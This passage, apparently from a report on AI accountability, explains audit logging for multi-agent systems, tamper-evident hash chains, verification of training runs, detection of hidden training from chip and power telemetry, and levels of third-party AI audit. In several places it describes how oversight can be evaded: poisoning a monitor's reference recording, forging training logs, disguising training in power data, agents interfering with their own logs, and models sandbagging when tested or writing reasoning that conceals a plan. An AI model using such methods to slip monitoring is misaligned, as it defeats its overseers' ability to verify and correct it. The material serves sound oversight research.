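Suppose a hospital's AI agent asks an insurer's agent to authorise an operation. The insurer's agent passes the medical question to a third company's agent, which misreads a scan report, and the insurer refuses. Each company has a log of its own part, so an investigator has to join the logs.

Matching records by time won't work on a busy service that produces thousands of events a second. Mahale proposes that every step carry an identifier for the whole task, its own step number and the number of the step whose output it used. All the companies would record a common identifier, and the documentation would name who holds which part of the record. If the hospital's request is step 7 of task H-5521, the insurer logs its first step as a continuation of H-5521, step 7, and passes the same reference on. The investigator can then trace the refusal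 back to the scan report.

The identifiers show the route, but she also needs to know on whose authority each agent acted. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe agents passing instructions and credentials along chains that companies seldom verify or assign responsibility for at each link. A2A, a protocol that Google published in 2025, lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes a card listing its capabilities and how others should authenticate to it. The card helps identify the agent, but it doesn't show what the hospital allowed the agent to do in this case. Every handover should therefore have its own entry, giving the agent that delegated, the agent that accepted, the permission it received and when it ends. *Agentic process evidence* cites a requirement from OWASP, a software security organisation, to log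 each human approval with the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome.

Companies will often be unwilling to share their logs with one another. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each publish a signed pointer containing the location of an entry, the model version and hashes of the relevant files. The hospital could then confirm that the insurer holds a matching record without seeing confidential material. The pointer would not include the reason for the refusal, so somebody still needs the right to open the entry itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that no shared mechanism exists for collecting evidence across companies, which also makes it harder to meet duties under data protection law. For now, the companies have to agree in their contracts on the identifiers and on who keeps which entries.

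### What a model writes about its reasons

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is worth keeping. If the third company's agent wrote that the scan showed no fracture, the investigator knows where to look. The text sometimes also contains a plan that the final answer conceals.

The model's written reasoning is still not a reliable account of why it acted. In a 2023 experiment cited by Ojewale and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Newer models may do better or worse, but a fluent explanation alone does not show why a model acted. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, and the log should record when they do.

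A better test of a cause is to change one step, run the system again and see whether the outcome changes. Mahale shows that this test can also mislead unless the log contains the right information. His example has four steps: an idle step with no effect, a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, another idle step, and a tool call that copies the retrieved value 90% of the time and returns the opposite value otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the tool call's value. In the run under investigation, both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

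If the investigator reruns the system from the first idle step with fresh randomness, the retrieval happens again and may now return 0, so the outcome averages 0.5, a fall of 0.5. Rerunning from the retrieval produces the same fall. This makes the idle step look as important as the retrieval, even though only the retrieval affected the result.

If the log contains the original random draws, she can change one step and keep the other draws the same. Changing the idle step now makes no difference, while changing the retrieval still lowers the average by 0.5. Even then, a score of zero doesn't prove that a step was harmless. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value, so the retrieval's two effects on the outcome cancel and it also scores zero, even though it is the decisive step.

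Mahale estimates that a provider can record the source of the randomness for free if it designs the system to do so, but cannot add this afterwards. A faithful rerun also needs the software and hardware versions and the contents of any outside databases at the time. It must not repeat actions with real effects, such as a payment. He derived these requirements from small artificial examples and has not tried them on a working service. Requiring all of them from every provider would be premature, but recording the randomness looks worthwhile for systems that make decisions about people.

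### How much data this produces

Take a large service with 10 million sessions a day, 50 events in each session and 2 kilobytes (kB) per event:

10,000,000 × 50 × 2 kB = 1 terabyte (TB) a day

Over six months (183 days), that makes 183 TB. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing it would cost about $3,700 a month, which is trivial for a company with that many users. Keeping it for ten years, as providers must do with technical documentation, would require about 3,650 TB of storage.

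The result depends heavily on the size of an event. Two kilobytes holds the metadata and at most a page of text. An agent often sends its whole working history back to the model at each step, and if that averages 400 kB, the same service produces 200 TB a day. The provider can avoid most of this by storing each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards. Some of the data Mahale wants for exact reruns is much larger. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens assigns a probability to each of them every time it writes a token. Storing those probabilities at two bytes each takes 200 kB per token, or 100 MB for a 500-token answer, so the provider could store them for only a small sample of sessions.

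Cost is therefore a poor excuse for not keeping ordinary logs. Searching 500 million events a day is harder than storing them, and Ojewale and colleagues accept that reviewers will need software to filter the records and flag anomalies. Privacy is a more serious objection to keeping logs.

### Privacy and deletion

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a complete audit trail would contain sensitive personal data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need (data minimisation), to keep it no longer than necessary and, in many cases, to delete it on request. A complete audit trail makes all three requirements harder to meet, because it involves recording more data, keeping it longer and preserving it intact.

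The AI Act doesn't fully resolve the conflict. datenschutz-notizen, a data protection site, treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for retention schedules, and notes that other laws can override the deployer's duty. The GDPR's right to deletion has an exception for data that a company must keep by law. But the Act prescribes no fields for most systems, so a company would struggle to show that the law required it to keep the full text of a conversation rather than just the time, the version and the result. Mahale would like execution records to be kept as long as the technical documentation, which is ten years. That would be hard to justify for full conversations, and he concedes that he has not examined how the GDPR would apply.

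Some business customers avoid the problem with a zero-retention contract, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after replying. This protects a law firm's clients, but it leaves the provider with nothing to examine after an incident. Since each party's duty under the Act covers only the logs it controls, such a contract should state that the customer keeps the log.

Courts can override these arrangements. In May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The newspaper wanted the logs as possible evidence that the model reproduced its articles. The order did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored logs of their conversations. The duty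 to keep new conversations ended that September, but for months OpenAI could not honour its normal deletion promise to millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. A company that stores user data therefore cannot guarantee that it will delete the data on schedule.

Tiered retention reduces the exposure. A provider could keep approvals, versions, test results and incident reports for ten years, since these take little space and contain few personal details about users. It could keep event metadata for six months and the text for 30 days. If metadata makes up a tenth of the service's daily terabyte, the provider would store 18 TB of metadata and 27 TB of text, or 45 TB instead of 183 TB. This schedule would be unlawful where the law requires the log to include the content itself, as with the matched inputs of a biometric system.

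When someone reports an incident, the provider should suspend deletion for the affected sessions and versions and continue deleting other records on schedule. Keeping a random sample of full sessions for longer, under stricter controls, would help with harms that nobody notices within 30 days.

Redaction removes names, addresses and account numbers before storage. It works well for many purposes but can destroy the evidence an investigator needs. Without the recordings, or at least some indication of accent, nobody could show that the ambulance system treated callers differently depending on their accent. One option is to keep such details for a small sample of calls, stored separately from callers' names. Replacing names with hashes offers less protection than it seems to, because anyone with a list of likely names can compute their hashes and look for a match.

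The provider can encrypt text that has to be kept and give the keys to a separate organisation, so that neither can read a conversation alone. The key-holder would release a key only for a stated incident and would log the release. If every user has a separate key, the provider can meet a deletion request by having that user's key destroyed. The text becomes unreadable, but the entry's time, model version and hash remain in the trail. This works only if no other copy of the key or the text survives, and backups are the most likely place to find one.

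## Making the record hard to alter and hard to leave incomplete

The ambulance service's entry for the March change ended with two hashes and a digital signature. If someone later deleted the words "no breakdown by accent", the hashes would stop matching and an investigator would know. But the hashes would still match if the duty manager had never entered his approval, or if the engineer had typed 94% agreement when the test had found 88%. For any log, an investigator has to check whether anyone changed an entry, whether anyone left one out, and whether each entry was true when it was written. Cryptography is good at exposing changes but helps very little with omissions and false entries, which investigators usually find only by comparing the log with outside evidence.

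### Chaining the entries

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte code from a file of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. In a hash chain, the software computes each new code from the new entry and the previous code together. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, writes the rule as

ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ evⱼ)

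where evⱼ is the j-th entry, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and ℓ₀ is a string of zeros.

In a toy version, each entry is a two-digit number. You get the next code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the entry and keeping the last two digits.

| Original entry | Code | Altered entry | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| 30 | 33 | 30 | 40 |
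| 85 | 16 | 85 | 65 |

Changing 45 to 46 changes every later code, so anyone who remembers that the log ended in 16 will notice. A forger could easily cheat the toy rule by also changing the third entry from 30 to 23, which brings its code back to 33 and leaves the ending at 16. Finding such a substitute is not feasible with SHA-256.

Checking one old entry against the end of a chain means working through every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining entries in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one code remains, called the root. Under the same toy rule, 12 and 45 give 29, 30 and 85 give 95, and 29 and 95 give a root of 98. To prove that 45 is in the log, the operator hands the auditor 12 and 95. She combines 12 with 45 to get 29, combines that with 95 to get 98, and compares the result with the root she already holds. She never sees 30 or 85. (Real systems hash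 each entry first, so she would not see 12 either.)

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a log of a billion entries needs 30 levels and a proof of 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 960 bytes, or about half a page of plain text.

### Why an outsider has to hold the root

Anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute all the codes after it. In the toy example, the log that ends in 65 is as consistent as the one that ends in 16. A developer could keep both and show one to the regulator and the other to an insurer, and each would pass every internal check. Computer scientists call this equivocation, or forking the log.

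The defence is to lodge the root with someone else before a dispute begins. If the ambulance service sends the regulator a root every hour, each computed partly from the last, it can no longer rewrite that morning's entries without contradicting the regulator's copy. If the regulator publishes the roots, other reviewers can check that they have seen the same log. A year of hourly roots takes up 280 kilobytes. The roots also expose backdating. If an approval dated 10 March first appears under a root lodged on 30 March, someone added it late.

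Kao's proof of "non-equivocation" shows only that nobody can feasibly build two different logs with the same final hash. This is narrower than the name suggests, because a developer could still show two reviewers different logs. The logs would have different final hashes, but neither reviewer would know unless they compared the hashes.

Who should hold the root depends on whom the parties already trust. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) puts it on a public blockchain, which suits companies that never agreed on a neutral party. Using measurements from a test network and assumed fees, the paper projects that recording one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the cheaper rate, the large service from the previous section, with its 500 million events a day, would pay about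 $11,500 a day. Recording one root a minute would cut that to about $3.30 a day, because the fee depends on the number of roots, not events.

A regulated developer has little need for a blockchain, since the law can name the body that receives the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. With any of these methods, the developer can still rewrite whatever it has logged since the last root, so the law should also set how often roots must be submitted.

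### What the protection costs

The flight recorder needs little time and storage. On the researchers' computer, plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the full system took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The system therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper's abstract overstates this overhead by presenting the full system's totals as what it adds. These figures come from artificial logs of up to 10,000 events. As a check, Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent.

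The researchers then tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits, missing the one to the last entry because there was no later code to check it against. Adding Merkle roots caught all ten, but the system detected forks only when the researchers compared them with roots stored outside the system. A 100% detection rate is mathematically expected, so the test mainly shows that the code works as designed. It provides little evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who steals the signing key or bypasses the recorder.

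Protecting records against crashes slows a system far more than hashing them does. Computers usually hold new data in memory before writing it to disk, and a crash before the write erases it. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that checks each request against a policy and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record has reached the disk. When the prototype didn't wait for the disk, it handled 27,193 requests a second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for every record, it handled about 242 a second with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Running more requests in parallel did not help, because a single lock keeps the records in order.

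Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot wouldn't notice 16 milliseconds, but the limit on volume matters because the large service averages about 5,800 events a second and would need about 24 of these logs running in parallel. A sensible compromise is to wait for the disk when recording an approval or a payment, and to write routine events in batches. Beshane ran his tests on one computer with one text-matching policy and no AI model, and he limits his claims to that setup. He had rebuilt the system after the released code for an earlier version failed to reproduce its published performance.

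Records can also disappear without anyone tampering. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, divided an agent's work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor, who reviews a shared ledger. The ledger was complete when the test cases ran one at a time. With two programs writing at once, it lost 9.66% of its records, and with eight it lost 31.32%. Locking the file and forcing each write to disk eliminated the loss in every repeat, but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the ledger also skipped damaged lines without warning.

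Jing used one Windows machine and a simple text file, so the percentages would not apply to a commercial database. But any auditor can repeat the test by sending a known number of events through a system at its busiest and counting the entries it records.

### Events that never reach the log

If four events enter the log and a fifth bypasses the recorder, the next event becomes entry 5 and every code still matches, so the omission goes undetected. Numbering the entries helps only if each event gets its number before anyone can drop it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and Beshane warns that whoever holds the signing key can leave out records before sealing a batch. A hash also doesn't show whether an entry was accurate when it was recorded. Beshane's prototype stores whatever model name and user name the calling program supplies.

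An AI system with enough access to its surroundings may also be able to interfere with its own record. Jing therefore kept the ledger outside the area where the agent could write. Recording at a gateway goes further, because every request, answer and tool call has to pass through a separate program or device that makes its own record instead of relying on the AI system's report. A gateway still misses anything that bypasses it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can issue a signed statement of which code is running, so that an outsider could check that nobody had replaced its code, but they leave this to future work.

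*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to a whole data centre by putting a device on every external link. The devices must capture all the traffic without slowing it much, and the operator must not be able to hide much information in traffic that looks ordinary. The design focuses on requests from paying customers. A training run confined to the data centre would leave few traces on the external links, so the paper suggests also tapping the internal network to capture data passing between chips.

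### Comparing the log with other records

An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with records that someone else keeps for another purpose. If the telephone company connected 9,850 emergency calls in March and the ranking log contains 9,600, she should ask about the other 250. Some callers will have hung up, so she needs to know how large the gap usually is. Cloud bills and network traffic totals allow similar comparisons. She can use a mismatch to estimate how much may be missing, but not what it contained.

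Training records can be reconciled against chip time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes compute accounting, in which an inspector checks that the declared work adds up to the total that the chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that data centres keep a register of workloads and show that large training runs could not fit into the remaining chip time.

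Take a data centre with 10,000 chips. Over 30 days it has 7.2 million chip-hours available, and its logs explain 6.5 million of them. If each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the other 700,000 chip-hours could supply:

700,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁴ operations

That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. One month's gap might look like idle time and maintenance, but ten such gaps would reach the threshold, so inspectors have to add up the gaps over time and across sites.

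Unannounced checks work without any second set of records. An inspector sends requests under an ordinary customer account and later asks for the matching entries. If the service drops a share *s* of its events at random, then *k* test requests will expose at least one omission with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

If a service drops 1% of events at random, an inspector who sends 300 requests has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing from the record. The chance is much lower if the company recognises the inspector or drops only the embarrassing events. Signed receipts like Beshane's would help in those cases, because any customer who kept one could demand the matching record, including customers whose cases would embarrass the company.

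Some omissions, such as a manager's verbal approval, leave no trace on any machine. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the methods governments could use soonest, since neither requires new technology. They rate the effectiveness of both as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. The paper envisages narrow, confidential reporting to an authorised body rather than to the public. Engineers can report a missing entry only if they know what the log contains, which is a good reason to let them read the entries about their own work.

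### Re-running parts of a training run

A developer's training record amounts to a claim that certain data and code produced certain weights. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning to test such claims. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier then reruns parts of the training and checks whether they produce the same weights. In 2023 Shavit proposed that chips log their own activity so that inspectors could verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and Choi and colleagues also worked on partial re-running. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCheck* that later researchers showed a forger could produce logs that passed the original proof-of-learning test with less work than honest training takes.

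SciCheck makes forgery harder by fixing the order of events. After each pass through the data, the developer submits a Merkle root of its checkpoints. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier will repeat, using information that nobody could have known beforehand. The formula for the inspector's test requests also gives the chance of catching a forger. If a tenth of the segments are fake, 29 checks have a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

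In 2,700 runs with three kinds of network, the system caught most of the tampering, mainly by re-running segments, and rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to spot cheating from training statistics alone, but those methods could not recognise a fake run that replayed statistics from a real one.

Their largest model had 500,000 parameters. The 400-billion-parameter model from the discussion of compute thresholds is 800,000 times larger, and its training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At the chip speed assumed above, that is 25 million chip-hours, or $50 million at $2 an hour. Dividing the run into 1,000 segments and repeating 29 of them would cost 2.9% of that, about $1.5 million. A checkpoint needs roughly 14 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser's working values, so 1,000 checkpoints would take up 5,600 TB and cost about $112,000 a month to store at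 the price used earlier. A regulator could plausibly require that much, but it could not require the full SciCheck procedure, which costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trains her own reference model.

Sampling can also miss violations. If a developer slipped forbidden data into one segment out of 1,000, the 29 checks would have a 2.9% chance of including that segment. Paying for more checks would raise that chance, but it would not reveal a model that the developer had trained and never declared. SciCheck covers only the runs that a developer submits and, by design, leaves earlier exploration unrecorded.

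### Why honest re-runs differ

Even an honest developer's run will not usually repeat exactly. Chips round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a small example:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

For a calculation whose exact answer is 0.002, NVIDIA's A100 chip returns 0.0020 and its L40S returns 0. Such differences build up quickly in training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two runs with the same starting model, random seed and settings had identical losses for the first two steps and diverged at the third step.

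A verifier therefore has to accept results that are close enough, and a dishonest developer can try to hide a change within that tolerance. One way to shrink the tolerance is to force the software to do everything in a fixed order, which slows it down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but that exact matches are not generally guaranteed across chip types or software versions. The verifier would then need the same hardware as the developer.

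Badash and colleagues remove part of that restriction. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips add and round, and reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, bit for bit, in every test. The verifier needs to know only which chip did the original work. The paper says this opens the way to efficient third-party audits of training, but the experiments covered only matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, and not a complete run spread over thousands of chips. Ordinary processors are also far slower at this work, so the method suits short segments.

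Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the weights or the data, and the verifier would not have to re-run anything. Training is harder to prove than a single answer because, as *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains, the proof must also cover the gradients, the optimiser's state and the random sampling. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies only how a checkpoint performs. The developer commits to the checkpoint, the auditor then chooses an evaluation, and the proof confirms the result. If such proofs become practical for large models, a developer could no longer report 94% for a test on which its model scored 88%.

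### Looking for undeclared training

Finding an undeclared training run requires evidence from the hardware. Chips already report their own power use, memory and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on more than 1,400 such records. It recognised training with about 98% accuracy, but Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that detection fell to 43% for the hardest disguised workloads. Operators can also falsify a chip's reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo avoided that problem by measuring the current with an external probe, and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on a single chip.

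Kimpson recorded a chip's electrical current while it did its declared work, then used a monitor to look for anything that differed from the recording. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. He used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the test day contained less than half an hour of declared requests, so the false alarm rate in a busy data centre is unknown.

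The monitor's weak point is the reference recording used to set its alarm level. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of reference recordings, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether and gave no sign of a fault. It still detected training that was run openly, so it would have passed a simple test. Inspectors would have to supervise the reference recording and test the monitor with work that closely resembles what the operator declared.

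A meter on the whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Large training runs alternate between heavy computing and lighter communication about once a second, which shows in the power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result with the disguise. All the power data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

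In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected operators to be able to get around chip-based and sensor-based verification until research had made substantial progress. The 2026 experiments made progress on single chips and in simulation, but they are still far from an inspection that a regulator could rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the difference between training and use may fade as developers get more of a model's ability from computation after training. Kimpson's monitor depends less on that difference because it compares any kind of work with the operator's declaration. But inspectors must first record every kind of work the operator declares, and Kimpson tested three kinds, one of which was an idle chip.

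## Who reviews the records, what they may see and who pays them

A reviewer who compares a log with telephone bills or supervises a power recording needs the skill to do it and the right to enter the building. The possible reviewers differ in what they can see, what they can make a company hand over and what they can tell the public.

| Reviewer | What they can usually see | What they can compel | What they can publish |
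|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit and the board | Almost anything, if they ask | Cooperation from staff | Whatever the company allows |
| External auditor | What the contract or the audit law covers | Little, but she can refuse to sign | An opinion, usually with redactions |
| Regulator | Company filings, and more where the law allows inspections | Documents and answers, with penalties for refusal | Findings, within secrecy rules |
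| AI safety institute | Models that developers choose to share | Usually nothing | Findings, often without the sensitive details |
| Court | Evidence that bears on one case | Documents and testimony | Its judgment, and evidence not under seal |
| Accredited researchers | Public products, and any data a law or company opens to them | Usually nothing | Papers |
| Affected people | Decisions about themselves | In some cases, an explanation | Their own experience |

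A company's own auditors can see the most. The ambulance service's internal audit team could have read the March entry the next morning, noticed that nobody had broken the test down by accent, and asked for a new test that same morning. But internal auditors work for the people whose mistakes they would expose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit too dependent on the company to reassure outsiders, even when the audit team is separate from the product teams.

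Government reviewers tend to have more authority but less information. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and publishes more about its methods and findings than its counterparts abroad, but developers take part in its evaluations voluntarily. A court can force a company to produce its records, but only for a dispute that has already begun. Researchers who test a product's security may have to break its terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would legally protect people who test in good faith. People affected by a system are often the first to notice a harm, but each sees only one decision.

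External auditors offer a compromise between publishing a company's records and keeping them secret. They sign a confidentiality agreement, read material the company would never publish, and tell outsiders whether it supports the company's claims. Many current proposals rely on these auditors, so the proposals' success depends heavily on how much the auditors can see and whether they can report bad news without losing income.

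### What each level of access can show

An auditor needs at least black-box access, which means being able to send inputs to the system and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that no audit can be informative with less, because only the system's own outputs provide concrete evidence about it. Black-box testing also works regardless of how the system is built. For the ambulance service, an auditor could hire actors to read the same scripts in different accents. If a call about chest pain ranks third in one accent and fortieth in another, the auditor has found the fault without needing to read the log.

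Black-box tests are much weaker evidence that a system *can't* do something. If a model refuses 500 requests for help with a pathogen, the auditor knows only that it refused those requests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for the claim in its title, which is compatible with treating black-box access as the minimum. To estimate the worst case, an auditor needs a version without the safety filters and permission to fine-tune it. With access to the weights and the model's internal calculations (white-box access), she can also look for signs that the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them.

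Many important claims are about the company, and an auditor cannot settle them by questioning the model. Minutes and staff interviews can show whether a committee approved a release beforehand. Deployment records, or a statistical fingerprint of the model's answers, can show whether customers are using the version the auditor tested. To check a developer's claim that it has trained no other large model, the auditor has to account for the developer's chips at every site.

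Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor sees and how much she has to trust the company. They estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
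| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff across several teams | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Undeclared training; faults in anything she did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights; live monitoring; internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undeclared training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
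| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separate audit teams; hardware checks; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and says the leading ones should soon meet the second. When it was published in January 2026, auditors had already tried out the first level, and the paper projected that the second would be practical by the middle of the year. It describes the top two levels as infeasible without new technology. The lower two are unlikely to catch fraud, so no audit available at the time could reliably expose a frontier developer determined to lie.

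The word "audited" can mislead. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions wouldn't call a first-level engagement an audit. An honest conclusion at that level might be that in three weeks of queries the auditor found no sign that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A sales team could shorten this to "independently audited for cybersecurity", and a hospital couldn't tell from that how little the auditor had seen. The audit report should state the level of the audit as well as its conclusion.

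A review should also state when its conclusion expires. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse, or drop to a lower level, when the developer changes something the certificate depends on, such as the model version or the safety filters. If a developer updates its model every three weeks, a certificate with a fixed one-year term could be out of date for most of that year.

### Trade secrets, security and personal data

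Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who copied the weights would have the most valuable part of the product, and the safety files may contain instructions that the model should refuse to give. An auditor who works for several developers could also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

A secure room addresses the risk that auditors will copy confidential records. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean rooms", where a small team studies confidential files but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. AI developers could have auditors work on site or on locked-down laptops, and could split the work so that the person reading the biosecurity tests never sees the training code.

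Secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a chip, could let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tests. A developer who knows the tests can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this with PySyft, software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

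An auditor can protect personal data by using inputs she wrote herself to answer many of her questions. When she needs real conversations, for example to learn how the ambulance system treated callers with accents, she can read a sample on site with the names removed and take away only the totals. National laws that restrict access to records are a harder problem. Chinese law requires companies to store some data locally and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad, and US export controls can bar foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. A developer that operates in both countries may need separate audit teams.

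Publishing a summary protects secrets but leaves readers unsure what the company cut. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, partly solved this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's work on sabotage risk. It read a safety document without redactions and could then say publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. This gives readers a judgment from outside the company, though they still have to trust METR.

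A secure room for reviewing records doesn't help if the company refuses to provide them. Financial auditors have long responded to such refusals by qualifying their opinion or declining to give one. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that AI auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds something without good reason. This gives the company a reason to disclose, provided that customers or regulators read the report and the auditor is willing to write it.

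### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditors are willing to report bad news comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change how audits worked for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants.

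Gujarat had required audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, took air and water samples, and filed a report with the plant and the regulator. The scheme was strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

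Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors were often not taking all the samples.

The experiment changed four things for the treatment group:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
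- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

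The researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, and found that 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, presumably because a very low reading might attract attention. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions in both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

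Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under both sets and still found more truthful reporting under the new rules. The same firms told the truth more often when doing so no longer lost them business, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also argue that the changes support each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant can bribe its randomly assigned auditor. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, even an independent auditor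 will be tempted to skip it.

Expecting the same 80% from AI audits would be rash. A second team can measure pollution again at the same pipe a few days later. It could also repeat a capability test on the same version of a model and compare the scores, but it would struggle to re-measure a judgement such as whether senior managers take safety seriously. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder still, and might push them towards whatever is easiest to count.

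There are also far fewer companies to audit. If six frontier developers each had one audit a year, back-checking 20% of those audits would mean repeating about one. It would make more sense to repeat a fifth of the tests, file checks and interviews in every audit, without telling the auditor in advance which fifth.

### Hiring algorithms in New York

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under Local Law 144, employers who use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

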